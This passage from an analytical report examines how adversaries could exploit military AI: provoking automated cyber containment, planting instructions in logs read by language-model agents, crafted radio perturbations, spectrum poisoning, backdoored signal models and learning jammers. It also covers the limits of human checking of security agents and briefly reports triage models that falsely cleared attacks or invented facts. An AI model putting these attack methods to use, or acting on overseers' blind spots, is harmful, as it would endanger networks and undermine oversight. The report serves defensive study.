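The test involved accounts, so it does not prove that an attacker can make Defender isolate healthy machines. Microsoft was still previewing Defender's ability to isolate machines in May 2026. The test setup was also far smaller than a military network, and a well-configured network might have protected the administrator's account. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave automatic containment on and exclude particular users or devices where necessary, and it says they can reverse the software's actions at any time.

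Microsoft also claims, based on its own customer data, that at least 99 per cent of the detections behind its automatic containment are correct. Even if that is right, it offers little protection here, because the hostile activity in Enriquez's test was real. Containment could do more damage than the intruder even if the detector were correct about every account.

Even without a deliberate provocation, automatic containment can confuse the people it is meant to help. Enriquez describes a 2025 incident in which one employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account within minutes and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts did not realise the software had done this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in senior security managers.

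The argument that an adversary could exploit automated defenders rests on how they are designed and on accidents. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) presents a language-model agent that reads raw intrusion alerts. In the paper's example, the agent first disconnects the server that the alert identifies as infected. An attacker who could make a healthy server appear in such an alert might get the agent to disconnect it, but the paper does not test this. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), researchers initially let the defending agents delete compromised user accounts. They withdrew the option because the simulated attacker usually took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine.

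Attackers can also provoke defences that use fixed rules. At the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2024, speakers planted text that matched a known malicious pattern and showed security software responding by deleting healthy data and even its own detection records. But an administrator can work out beforehand what will trigger a written rule, which is much harder with a learned model that combines many signals.

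This matters to the Army because it wants Project Griffin's response system, IRON, to act through products such as Microsoft Defender. DefenseScoop reports that the Army also requested adjustable confidence thresholds and a complete record of every action. Higher thresholds might not have helped in Enriquez's test, where the software already reported high confidence. The power to halt or reverse IRON's actions would help administrators, provided they can still log in after an automatic response has disabled their ordinary accounts.

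Wayne Sok, the Army product manager, has a similar worry about agents in general. He asked companies to help the Army introduce them securely "so that it doesn't inadvertently increase our attack surface", meaning the number of places an enemy can attack.

### Would real intruders use these methods?

The best-known objection takes its name from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which argues that actual attackers get past learned systems with simple tactics. An intruder with an administrator's password, for example, has little reason to study a neural network. According to the paper, this is why security staff have paid little attention to the elaborate attacks in research papers.

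Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, discusses AI attackers in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He notes that worms have spread without human direction since 1988, and that familiar measures stop even the fastest attacks without AI. If he is right, a force may gain more from fixing known weaknesses than from hardening its detectors against exotic attacks.

The objection is convincing for gradient-based evasion and slow poisoning, which require skill, patience and knowledge of the model. It is much weaker for planted instructions and provoked outages. Pandey and Bhujang's attacker needed no password and knew only that a language model would read the logs. Enriquez did not need to compute gradients, because ordinary hostile behaviour was enough to trigger the response.

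Capable AI attackers weaken the objection further by making expertise easier to obtain. Masukawa and colleagues trained and ran their attackers on three high-end graphics processors, which any state and many criminal groups could afford. But the attackers still needed access to the defender for practice, which a language model cannot provide by itself. Military adversaries are more likely than criminals to make this effort, because criminals can pick another victim if a network is difficult to attack.

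AI attackers have also failed in tests. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) set 2,400 AI agents, some of which took increasing care to hide, against a protected industrial controller. A gate and the device's own checks blocked every command that would have changed the plant's settings. The tests used synthetic devices, though, and a controller accepts far fewer kinds of command than an office network does.

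*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and finds no single answer to which side AI would help. One of the attacker's advantages it lists is that defence has to be reliable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker's agent can fail hundreds of times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a command post even once may cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

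## How can an adversary exploit learned radios?

Anyone within range can send energy into a radio's antenna, whereas an intruder has to get a file or a line of text in front of a network's defences. An adversary can use this access to change how a classifier labels a signal, make a free channel look busy, or learn which channel a radio will choose next. In tests on stored data, a carefully shaped disturbance misleads a classifier far more than noise of the same power. There is much less public evidence that this works with real transmitters, and simpler methods may work just as well.

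### A small added waveform

Suppose a receiver is trying to identify the modulation of a signal x while an attacker transmits a second waveform, d. The receiver hears

r = h₁x + h₂d + n

Here h₁ is the effect of the path from the sender, h₂ is the effect of the path from the attacker, and n is noise. The attacker chooses d so that the classifier gives r the wrong label, but keeps the power of d below a limit. The attacker's amplifier may impose this limit, or the attacker may choose it to stay unnoticed. Researchers usually call d imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise.

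An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient of its score with respect to the input signal, just as they could for an image. The fast gradient method changes the signal in a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and scales the disturbance back to the permitted power after each one, which usually makes it more effective than the single-step method.

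If a model's score responds linearly to small changes, a disturbance that follows the gradient changes the score about √N times as much as random noise of the same power, where N is the number of inputs. Noise pushes some inputs the right way and others the wrong way, so most of its effect cancels out. A recording of 128 IQ samples has 256 inputs, so noise would need about 256 times the power, or 24 decibels more, to move the score as far. This is a rough estimate, and the advantage varies because real networks do not respond linearly.

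In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), Sadeghi and Larsson reported that crafted disturbances did more damage to modulation classifiers than conventional jamming of equal power. They used signals from a synthetic dataset and added the disturbances in software. Much of the later research has done the same, so it leaves out most of what makes the attack difficult in the field.

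### Unknown path, timing and model

The attacker controls the disturbance d, but the receiver picks up h₂d, which is d after the radio path has altered it. If the path shifts the phase of the disturbance by an angle θ, its effect on the score changes roughly in proportion to cos θ. A shift of 60 degrees halves the effect, and a shift of 180 degrees reverses it, so the disturbance helps the classifier. At 3 GHz, a 5-centimetre change in the path's length is enough to reverse the effect. An attacker in a moving vehicle would therefore need to measure the path to the enemy's receiver continually, but a receiver that only listens sends no signal the attacker could use to measure it.

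Timing the disturbance is also difficult. A receiver that takes two million samples a second takes one every half microsecond, and a radio wave travels 150 metres in that time. If the attacker misjudges the difference in length between the two paths by 150 metres, the disturbance arrives one sample early or late.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined several of these limits in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. They trained networks to recognise ten LoRa transmitters, which are low-power radios for connected devices. The signals were recorded in an office, with each transmitter two metres from the receiver. The researchers then looked for a universal perturbation, a single fixed disturbance that works on almost any packet, because an attacker has no time to calculate a new one for each transmission.

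Each LoRa packet opens with eight identical symbols lasting about a millisecond each. In the experiment, the attacker used the first two to find the timing, then waited up to another millisecond before disturbing the rest. This weakened the attack, although more power could make up much of the loss. An attacker who transmitted continuously without finding the timing did worse. A military radio that sends shorter bursts would leave an attacker less to disturb.

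An attacker can fool a learned radio without knowing its model. The attacker trains a substitute on similar signals and designs a disturbance against it, which may also fool the target. When Ma and colleagues tried this with six network designs, the target mislabelled between 49 and 90 per cent of packets, depending on which designs served as substitute and target. The figure stopped near 90 per cent because a strong universal perturbation made every packet look as if it came from one device, so the target was still right about that device's own packets, a tenth of the total.

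In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues found a similar weakness in an image classifier. An attacker with an exact copy of the classifier cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the right design still cut it to 18 per cent. They warn that their classifier and dataset were simple, and that the attacker's data came from the same collection as the training data, which probably helped.

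### How much worse is a crafted signal than ordinary jamming?

An attacker who could do the same damage with plain noise would have little reason to study the model. Ma and colleagues therefore compared their attacks with random noise of the same power. RAND compared an attack on voice recordings with three crude changes, two of which appear here:

| Test | Crafted disturbance | Noise or crude change |
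|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting, attacker knows the model, disturbance at a thousandth of the signal's power | Accuracy falls from 97.6% to 5.2% | Hardly any effect |
| Fingerprinting, different devices and model, late start, disturbance at about a sixtieth of the signal's power | 81.7% of packets misclassified | Probably under 1% misclassified |
| Recognising speakers from voice recordings | Accuracy falls from 82% to 70% | 56% with added static, 32% with a reduced sampling rate |

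The second fingerprinting test is more relevant to a real attacker. Ma and colleagues put the crafted disturbance's success rate at 81.7 per cent, which they describe as "81.3% higher" than that of noise. If they mean percentage points, noise misled the system only 0.4 per cent of the time. Their conclusion gives the success rate as 80.5 per cent, but at either figure the crafted disturbance has a very large advantage over noise.

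However, they added the disturbance to a processed picture of each signal inside the computer. The test therefore leaves out h₂ and does not show that a transmitter could produce a wave that the receiver would turn into the same disturbance. The power ratio refers to the processed data, so an attacker cannot use it to work out how many watts to transmit.

In RAND's test, by contrast, crude methods worked better than a crafted disturbance, but the comparison favoured them. The researchers did not give the static and the crafted disturbance equal power, and they used an attack designed for software that transcribes speech. The test does show that someone can avoid voice recognition effectively without knowing anything about the model. Lowering the sampling rate worked best, and human listeners did not notice the change.

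Tests over cables and through the air are scarcer. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier attack on radio fingerprinting that used signals collected through a wired connection, and another that allowed for fading paths but ran only in simulation. The model targeted in the simulation was only 61 per cent accurate even without an attack. RAND sent its altered voice recordings over a small radio, and noise picked up on the way made the attack ineffective. But unaltered recordings also arrived too noisy for the transcription software to work, so this was a poor test of whether a crafted signal can survive transmission.

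An attacker may also want a fingerprinting system to give one specific wrong answer. With full knowledge of the model, Ma and colleagues made 71.6 per cent of packets look as if they came from a chosen device, using about a three-hundredth of the signal's power, but they needed roughly a third of the signal's power to reach 98.9 per cent. Such an attack would let an impostor pass as an authorised radio, but it takes far more power than causing any misidentification at all.

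### Disguising one's own signal

Path and timing matter much less if the attacker and the sender are the same. Suppose an army wants to hide its modulation from enemy eavesdroppers. It can add d to its own signal before transmission, so the eavesdropper hears

r = h₁(x + d) + n

When a transmitter adds a crafted disturbance to its own signal, the two take the same path and arrive synchronised. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes this scenario on a battlefield, with allied forces as the eavesdroppers. This is probably the most practical use of a crafted disturbance, though the transmitting side still has to guess which classifier the eavesdropper uses.

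The disguise also makes the signal harder for the army's own receiver to decode. If the wanted signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and the disturbance is as strong as the noise, the receiver's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to about 7 decibels. Each extra bit per symbol usually requires about 3 decibels, so the army may have to send one bit fewer with each symbol. If the perturbation d is universal, the receiver could store it beforehand and subtract it, but an enemy who captured the radio might then learn d as well.

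RAND concludes that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are less of a risk than academic papers imply, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. For radios, one such method is to transmit with a modulation or hardware absent from the model's training data, since classifiers lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar signals even without an attacker.

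The RAND study's signals experiment concerned voices, and the study did not test a modulation classifier or a fingerprinting system. It also left out deception with false signals and attacks delivered through a hacked network. Its sources date from 2022 or earlier. Even then, the researchers thought that attacks on audio systems "could be approaching operational relevance", because newer attacks needed less knowledge and some worked through the air in quiet laboratories. The study's conclusion is a good reason to doubt claims based on digital tests alone, but it does not establish whether attacks on learned radios are practical.

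### False activity on the spectrum

A cognitive radio usually listens before it transmits. An enemy can exploit this by transmitting only while the radio is listening, so that a free channel looks busy. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek studied a version of this in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (2019). An ordinary burst of energy is enough, without a carefully calculated waveform, because the burst is real activity that the radio correctly detects.

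An enemy who knows when a radio listens can save power by transmitting only at those times. If the radio listens for 5 milliseconds in every 100, the enemy needs to transmit for only 5 per cent of the time, while a conventional jammer would have to cover the other 95 milliseconds, when the radio sends its data. Short bursts also give the defender less time to locate the transmitter. The radio can make the attack harder by listening at irregular times, but the enemy may then transmit more often.

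A careful enemy can imitate a signal that the radio gives way to, such as that of an allied network with priority on the channel. It can also fill most channels with false activity, leave one free, and monitor that one to intercept transmissions or locate their source. Because the link would still work, the radio's users might never learn that the enemy had chosen the channel.

False signals can also waste people's time. In RAND's scenario, analysts check every detection of a valuable target, so decoys could overwhelm them until they had to ignore the software. A dozen cheap transmitters imitating a headquarters could similarly overwhelm a unit monitoring the spectrum. RAND adds that once the defender recognises a decoy, it can train the software on that example, so the same decoy may not work for long.

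### Poisoned and backdoored signal models

False activity can do harm for longer if the radio learns from the signals it receives. A radio that has received false signals on a good channel every morning for a week may keep avoiding that channel after the enemy has stopped transmitting. The enemy can poison the radio's learning in this way without access to the unit's computers.

Fingerprinting systems have a similar weakness if they update their record of each device as its signal drifts. An impostor that passes as an authorised radio once could then gradually shift that record, as an intruder can shift an anomaly detector's average. Comparing each signal with the original record would reveal this, but the system might also reject the genuine radio when hot weather changes its signal.

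Backdoors could suit radio attacks especially well. Ma and colleagues cite research on backdoors in fingerprinting models, in which an attacker plants triggers during training. The attacker can train the model to recognise the trigger at many phases, delays and noise levels, so that the trigger still works whatever path the signal takes. An attacker who has only the finished model must instead fit the disturbance to the path. Once the model is in use, anyone who knows the trigger can activate the backdoor from a distance with an ordinary transmitter.

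Planting a backdoor in a radio's learned model may be harder than building a jammer, but a state intelligence service might still consider it worthwhile if many enemy radios will use the same model.

### How a radio learns to avoid jamming

A simple jammer follows a pattern, such as sweeping through the channels in order. A radio can learn to avoid it through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for cyber defence agents. One common version, Q-learning, keeps a table with a value for each channel in each situation. Here the situation is the channel where the radio last heard the jammer.

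1. The radio notes which channel the jammer just used.
2. It looks up that row of the table and usually picks the channel with the highest value. Occasionally it tries another at random.
3. It transmits and waits for an acknowledgement. The reward is 1 if the message gets through and −1 if it does not.
4. It updates the value of the channel it chose, and the cycle starts again.

If the radio's choice does not affect what the jammer does next, the update can be as simple as

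new Q = Q + a(reward − Q)

where a, the learning rate, sets how much the latest result counts. With a at 0.5 and a starting value of 0, one success raises the value to 0.5 and a second raises it to 0.75. If the jammer always moves from channel 1 to channel 2, the radio soon gives channel 2 a low value in the row for channel 1 and goes elsewhere.

At a learning rate of 0.1, a channel that has long worked perfectly has a value close to 1, which drops below zero only after seven failures in a row. At 0.5, one failure brings it to zero. A radio that learns slowly therefore keeps using a channel after the enemy has started to jam it. One that learns quickly abandons good channels after a single accidental failure, and an enemy can drive it from channel to channel with a few short bursts.

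### What happens when the jammer learns too

A jammer can keep its own table of which channel the radio uses after each situation, then jam the most likely one. However, it can't observe directly whether the radio's message arrived, and may have to infer this from a repeated transmission, a missing acknowledgement or a change of channel.

A radio that always uses the channel it has learned is best for each situation is predictable, and a jammer that has learned the same pattern can block every message. Retraining the radio helps only until the jammer learns the new pattern. If the radio chooses at random among 20 equally good channels, a jammer that can block one channel at a time succeeds 5 per cent of the time, however closely it has studied the radio. If the radio sends 40 per cent of its messages on one channel, the jammer can block 40 per cent by staying on that channel.

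Choosing at random is harder when some channels are better than others. Suppose two channels deliver 90 per cent of messages when nobody jams them, a third delivers 60 per cent, and the jammer can block any one of the three. A radio that always uses one good channel delivers nothing once the jammer learns this. If it chooses at random between the two good channels, it delivers 45 per cent. The best strategy uses each good channel two-sevenths of the time and the poor one three-sevenths, which delivers about 51 per cent. An algorithm that simply follows the highest reward would not find this strategy, because it requires using the worst channel most often.

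Conventional frequency hopping with a secret, random-looking sequence already gives much of this protection, as long as the enemy doesn't obtain the secret. Learning helps more when the jammer does not adapt, or when interference makes some channels useless. A sensible design might let the model exclude bad channels and use a secret sequence to order the rest. An enemy could still create false activity on good channels so that the model excludes them, leaving fewer for the radio to use.

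India's Defence Research and Development Organisation is planning a vehicle-mounted jammer to counter AI-enabled radios, according to The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios*. The jammer is required to detect and jam radios between 30 and 6,000 MHz at a range of 20 kilometres, even if they change frequency 2,000 times a second. The organisation was still looking for industrial partners to design and build it, so these figures are requirements rather than measured performance.

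A jammer that could predict a radio's next frequency would not have to search for it or spread power over the whole range. A radio that hops 2,000 times a second spends half a millisecond on each frequency. If the jammer is 20 kilometres from two radios that are close together, the signal takes about 67 microseconds to reach it and the jamming takes as long to return. That leaves less than 370 microseconds to find the new frequency and disrupt the message. Spreading 1,000 watts across the whole 5,970 MHz range instead would waste nearly all of the power, because each megahertz would get only about 0.17 watts. The Tribune does not report whether the Indian system will use a learned model.

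### How well do defences for radio classifiers work?

A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it may fail once an enemy learns about it, so the table shows whether each test included an attacker who knew about the defence. All results come from stored signals, and the attack is PGD unless the table names another.

| Defence | Result | Did the attacker know of it? |
|---|---|---|
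| Reject suspect signals | Almost 20% more accurate than an undefended network, against a universal perturbation as strong as the noise | Yes |
| Adversarial training, large network | 86.3%, 82.2% and 63.1% accuracy with disturbances 30, 20 and 10 decibels below the noise | Yes |
| Adversarial training, compact network | 78.8%, 74.5% and 50.8% accuracy at the same levels | Yes |
| Adversarial training with an attack detector | 32% of attacks missed when as strong as the noise | Yes |
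| Denoising | 37 to 42% accuracy, depending on the attack's strength | No such test reported |

*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passes the neural network's internal features to a second classifier, which scores each modulation and rejects the signal if no score is high enough. The researchers set the threshold so that the system also rejected 10 per cent of the clean signals it would have labelled correctly. At that setting, a station that would otherwise label 10,000 clean signals correctly each day would lose about 1,000 of those labels, even without an attack.

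In adversarial training, a network learns from a mix of clean and altered signals, all correctly labelled. The method needs a fairly large network to work well. The compact network in the table has about 231,000 parameters, against 802,000 in the large one, and was 12 percentage points less accurate under the strongest of the three attacks. Handheld radios have little power or memory to spare, so Zhang and colleagues train a compact network to focus on the same parts of a signal as a large, adversarially trained one.

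*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that labels a signal's modulation and checks whether somebody has altered the signal. If it detects an attack, the operator can distrust the label or switch to an older statistical method. When the disturbance was as strong as the noise, almost every attack got past an undefended network and three defended ones. The new network missed 32 per cent of attacks, although the researchers had designed them to evade both its detector and its classifier.

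One of the three defended networks used the rejection system, which had done well against universal perturbations of the same strength. The system failed against projected gradient descent (PGD) because PGD fits each perturbation to one signal. An attacker in the field would struggle to do that to someone else's transmission, so universal perturbations may better represent the threat from a jammer. An army that disguises its own signals can prepare each perturbation in advance, which makes PGD a realistic threat in that case.

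Denoising is meant to remove an attacker's disturbance before the signal is classified. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, mixed clean signals with random noise and trained a network to recover the originals. The operator must set how much noise the network assumes. If it assumes too little, some of the attack survives, and if it assumes too much, it damages the signal. Accuracy on clean signals was 80.4 per cent at the weakest setting tested and 37.7 per cent at the strongest.

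Liu and colleagues chose a setting that gave their method 70 per cent accuracy on clean signals, compared with about 63.5 per cent for adversarial training. They report this as a 10.2 per cent improvement, which is a relative figure. The method also did better against some kinds of attack that the adversarially trained network had not been trained on. In one case it kept 60.1 per cent accuracy while the other network fell to 30.2 per cent. Another attack still cut the method's accuracy to 22.8 per cent.

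In the reported tests, the attacker did not account for the denoiser when calculating the disturbance. An informed attacker could look for a disturbance that survives denoising, much as attackers have adapted to filters for planted instructions in language models. Until somebody tests this, it is unsafe to rank denoising above adversarial training. But training the denoiser took only 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.7 for adversarial training, so a force could retrain it often.

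None of these results is a mathematical guarantee, and a new attack may do better than the ones in the table. RAND's Zhang and colleagues therefore emphasise quick recovery. They cite the contest over radar and radio in the Second World War, where the side that noticed sooner that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement gained an advantage. They estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks and distributing a software update only hours, but training personnel could take weeks.

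They could not give a typical time for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often people check the model's work.

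## Can people still run the network when the learned component fails?

People have to notice when a learned component goes wrong, and do its work themselves if they switch it off. Experiments suggest that security analysts often miss an attack when an AI tool has wrongly labelled it harmless. There is much less evidence on whether analysts lose the ability to work without the tool, and the best of it comes from medicine.

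### Bias, lost skill and skill never learned

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong output because a machine produced it, does harm while the component is running. A lack of manual skill may stay hidden until the component stops. Experienced staff may have forgotten how to do the work by hand, and newer staff may never have learned, because software was already doing the junior work when they arrived.

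| Effect | In a cyber watch team | In a radio crew |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | An analyst closes an alert about a real intrusion because the tool called it harmless | An operator keeps sending on a jammed channel because the radio rates it as clear |
| Loss of skill | An analyst who could once trace an intruder through raw logs in an hour now needs a whole shift | An operator who once loaded frequency lists from memory has to look up every step |
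| Skill never learned | A recruit has only seen finished reports and does not know which log to open | A recruit cannot tell a jammed channel from a faulty antenna |

Practice with the tool switched off can restore a rusty skill, but it does little to reduce automation bias, because people have to learn to doubt the tool while it is running. An analyst who is out of practice may need only a short refresher, but a recruit who never learned the skill needs the whole course, which nobody can teach during an attack.

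### Experiments with security analysts

The strongest evidence on automation bias in network defence comes from a randomised trial of a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing. Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, describes the trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. In it, 167 professional analysts each labelled 25 emails as malicious or not. One group worked unaided. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short reason, and knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95 per cent of the time. A third got the emails in the agent's order but knew nothing about the agent.

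The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue, a harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and a malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict.

| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Saw the verdict | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Labelled it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious, correct | Labelled it not malicious | 86% | 65% |
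| Malicious, wrong | Wrongly labelled it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, wrong | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts are statistically significant. The agent improved analysts' performance when such a verdict was right and seriously harmed it when the verdict was wrong. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the false verdict missed the malicious email, compared with about 9 of the 52 who worked unaided. The order of the emails may explain part of the gap, because the agent put everything it labelled harmless at the end of the queue, while the unaided group got its emails in random order.

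Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. With those emails hidden, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute. But if the agent recognised only 80 per cent of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, nobody would review the 20 per cent it missed. Analysts and agent together would then catch 70 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for unaided analysts, although that difference was not statistically significant.

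*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a field study in a university's security centre, gives a more favourable picture of analysts' judgement, though with the same possible blind spot. The researchers built a language-model assistant that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of the draft for 91 per cent of the alerts but kept its verdict for only 67 per cent. For example, the assistant was unsure about 15 alerts involving a kind of web tunnel, but the analysts closed the alerts as harmless because they knew students often set up such tunnels. One analyst also caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from.

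However, when the analysts changed a verdict, they made it milder in 34 of 36 cases. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts. They may have been right every time, but nobody checked the alerts independently, so the study could not detect an attack that both the assistant and the analyst missed.

Language models can often give false reassurance. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark without human analysts in which language-model triage missed 40.4 per cent of attacks. A redesigned system missed 3.1 per cent. It reviewed each conclusion in a separate context and required stronger evidence before closing an alert.

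In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) relays an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay more attention to systems that often fail. The benchmark figures suggest that this argument has a limit. If people missed 46 per cent of the weaker system's errors, as in Bono's trial, about 19 attacks in 100 would get through. The better system would let through only about three, even if people caught none of its errors. But its error rate could rise on an unfamiliar network, after its users had stopped checking it closely.

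Practitioners who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than invented facts, yet many still wanted to adopt language models, citing competitive pressure. The paper proposes an experiment comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI. This experiment would be closer to a military watch than Bono's trial or the university study. Radio crews need a similar experiment, since those two studies concern office networks.

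### Does skill fade when software does the work?

The most relevant measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. These measurements apply to military networks only by analogy.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland, comparing colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

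A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before that period and 27.2 per cent after it. The margin of error allows for a fall to about 23 per cent. The seven less experienced doctors did not lose skill either, although three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. A modest loss within months is therefore possible, but these two studies do not establish it.

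The loss of skill could be greater in cyber defence. Colonoscopy software marks suspicious spots on a video that the doctor is still watching, so the doctor keeps practising the search. An alert sorter, however, hides most alerts from the analyst, and an agent may carry out the whole investigation. Analysts do have the advantage that they can often stop to consult a manual or a colleague. But hospitals can track how often each doctor finds a growth, whereas a watch team rarely knows how many intrusions it should have found, so its unaided skill could decline for a long time before anybody noticed.

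### How many decisions can a person check?

Human approval is supposed to stop an agent's mistakes before they do harm, but it works only if people have time to examine what they approve. In Bono's trial, analysts needed 50 to 57 seconds per email, which is 63 to 71 emails an hour. In the university study, the three most frequent users had median times of 7.6 to 20.6 minutes to close an alert, or roughly three to eight alerts an hour. The alert times include interruptions and waiting for the assistant.

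If an agent proposes an action every ten seconds, checking all 360 actions an hour would take five or six people working at the pace of the phishing trial, or about 46 working at the pace of the fastest university analyst. A force that bought the agent because people were too slow loses much of the benefit if the agent has to wait for them. The approval offers little protection if people keep pace by approving actions they have not read.

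A force can instead approve certain types of action in advance and check the results later. The US Army seems to be taking this approach with Project Griffin, its automated-response system. The Army's cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, told a conference in October that the system's responses would stay within limits set by a human operator (MeriTalk, 2026). He also said that an operator "doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly" (The Vanguard USA). Army Cyber Command wants even less supervision for a planned offensive tool, which must work with "minimal human oversight" (Help Net Security, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, 2026).

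For now, the agents of the command's Task Force Lexington check in with human teams every day. Lieutenant General Eubank's claims imply that an agent works about ninety times as fast as an officer. If so, a person who spent eight hours checking eight hours of one agent's work would have 40 seconds to check what would take an officer an hour to do. Checking is usually quicker than doing, but a daily check would probably still have to rely on samples.

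Checking a random sample of an agent's decisions can reveal a persistent fault. If the agent gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and a checker reads 100 at random each day, the checker has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an error on any one day, but about a 95 per cent chance over 30 days. The checker still has to recognise the error, and by then a wrongly disconnected command post may have been offline for weeks.

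The command plans to give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) offers some support for this approach. In its simulated security centre, analysts first verified everything an assistant suggested, and their trust grew as the assistant's autonomy increased in steps. But people can come to trust an assistant more even when it hasn't become more accurate.

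Automation bias could also distort the record the command bases its decisions on. Suppose an agent wrongly clears 20 hostile events in a month. Checkers who performed like Bono's unaided analysts would find about 17 of these errors, while checkers who performed like the analysts shown the verdict would find about 11. The command's governance board would then see about a third fewer errors and might loosen control too soon. To guard against this, some staff could judge a sample of events without seeing the agent's verdict, and supervisors could plant known errors. The command has not said publicly whether it does either.

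*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

### Training with AI and drills without it

In November 2026, the Pentagon official Mark Gorak announced that training for all its cybersecurity roles would include AI as a "fundamental requirement". *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that there are 79 such roles and that the department is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. The department also plans to give applicants a timed test on a cyber range, an isolated practice network. Gorak encouraged applicants to use AI and suggested that they would not finish in 30 minutes without it.

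AI training could reduce automation bias if it taught staff where the tools fail. But a test that applicants can pass only with AI measures the person and the tool together, so it does not show what the person could do alone. In the remarks Vincent reports, Gorak did not mention practice without AI.

Military planners already expect to lose communications. In Losey (2023), *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, an Army doctrine analyst says units must be able to operate with degraded links, and a think-tank researcher advises assuming that communications will fail in some places.

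Some people in and around the Army want similar preparation for losing AI. Reid (2026) argues in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* that commanders should decide which tasks soldiers must be able to do without machine help, then train and assess them on those tasks. Colonel Ryan Bell of the 101st Airborne Division, discussing ground combat, told Siegel in *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled “Drone Contact” Layer for Combat* that his soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it", so his unit concentrated its training on the basics. Army cyber teams may hold drills with their agents switched off, but they have not publicised any.

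Teams can practise working without AI tools while keeping the live network guarded. A watch team could work through two similar recordings of network traffic, each with a few staged intrusions, using its AI tools on only one. The difference in what it found would give a rough measure of how much it depends on the tools. A radio crew could turn off automatic channel selection and choose frequencies by hand during practice jamming. Spending one shift in twenty on drills would be a considerable loss of working time for a workforce that is already about a tenth short of staff.

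### Does automation free people for harder work?

Supporters of automation reply that it frees scarce staff for harder work, and some evidence supports this. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their assistant saved its three most frequent users 30 to 50 per cent of their time per alert. That figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, but one of them said the assistant left more time for deeper analysis.

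The Army's evidence is weaker on this point. An agent is said to have saved staff of the 101st Airborne Division 85 hours on one cyber workflow, but MeriTalk does not report how they used the time. With so many posts empty, commanders may use it to cover vacancies. That would help, but would leave nobody free to take the work back if the agent failed.

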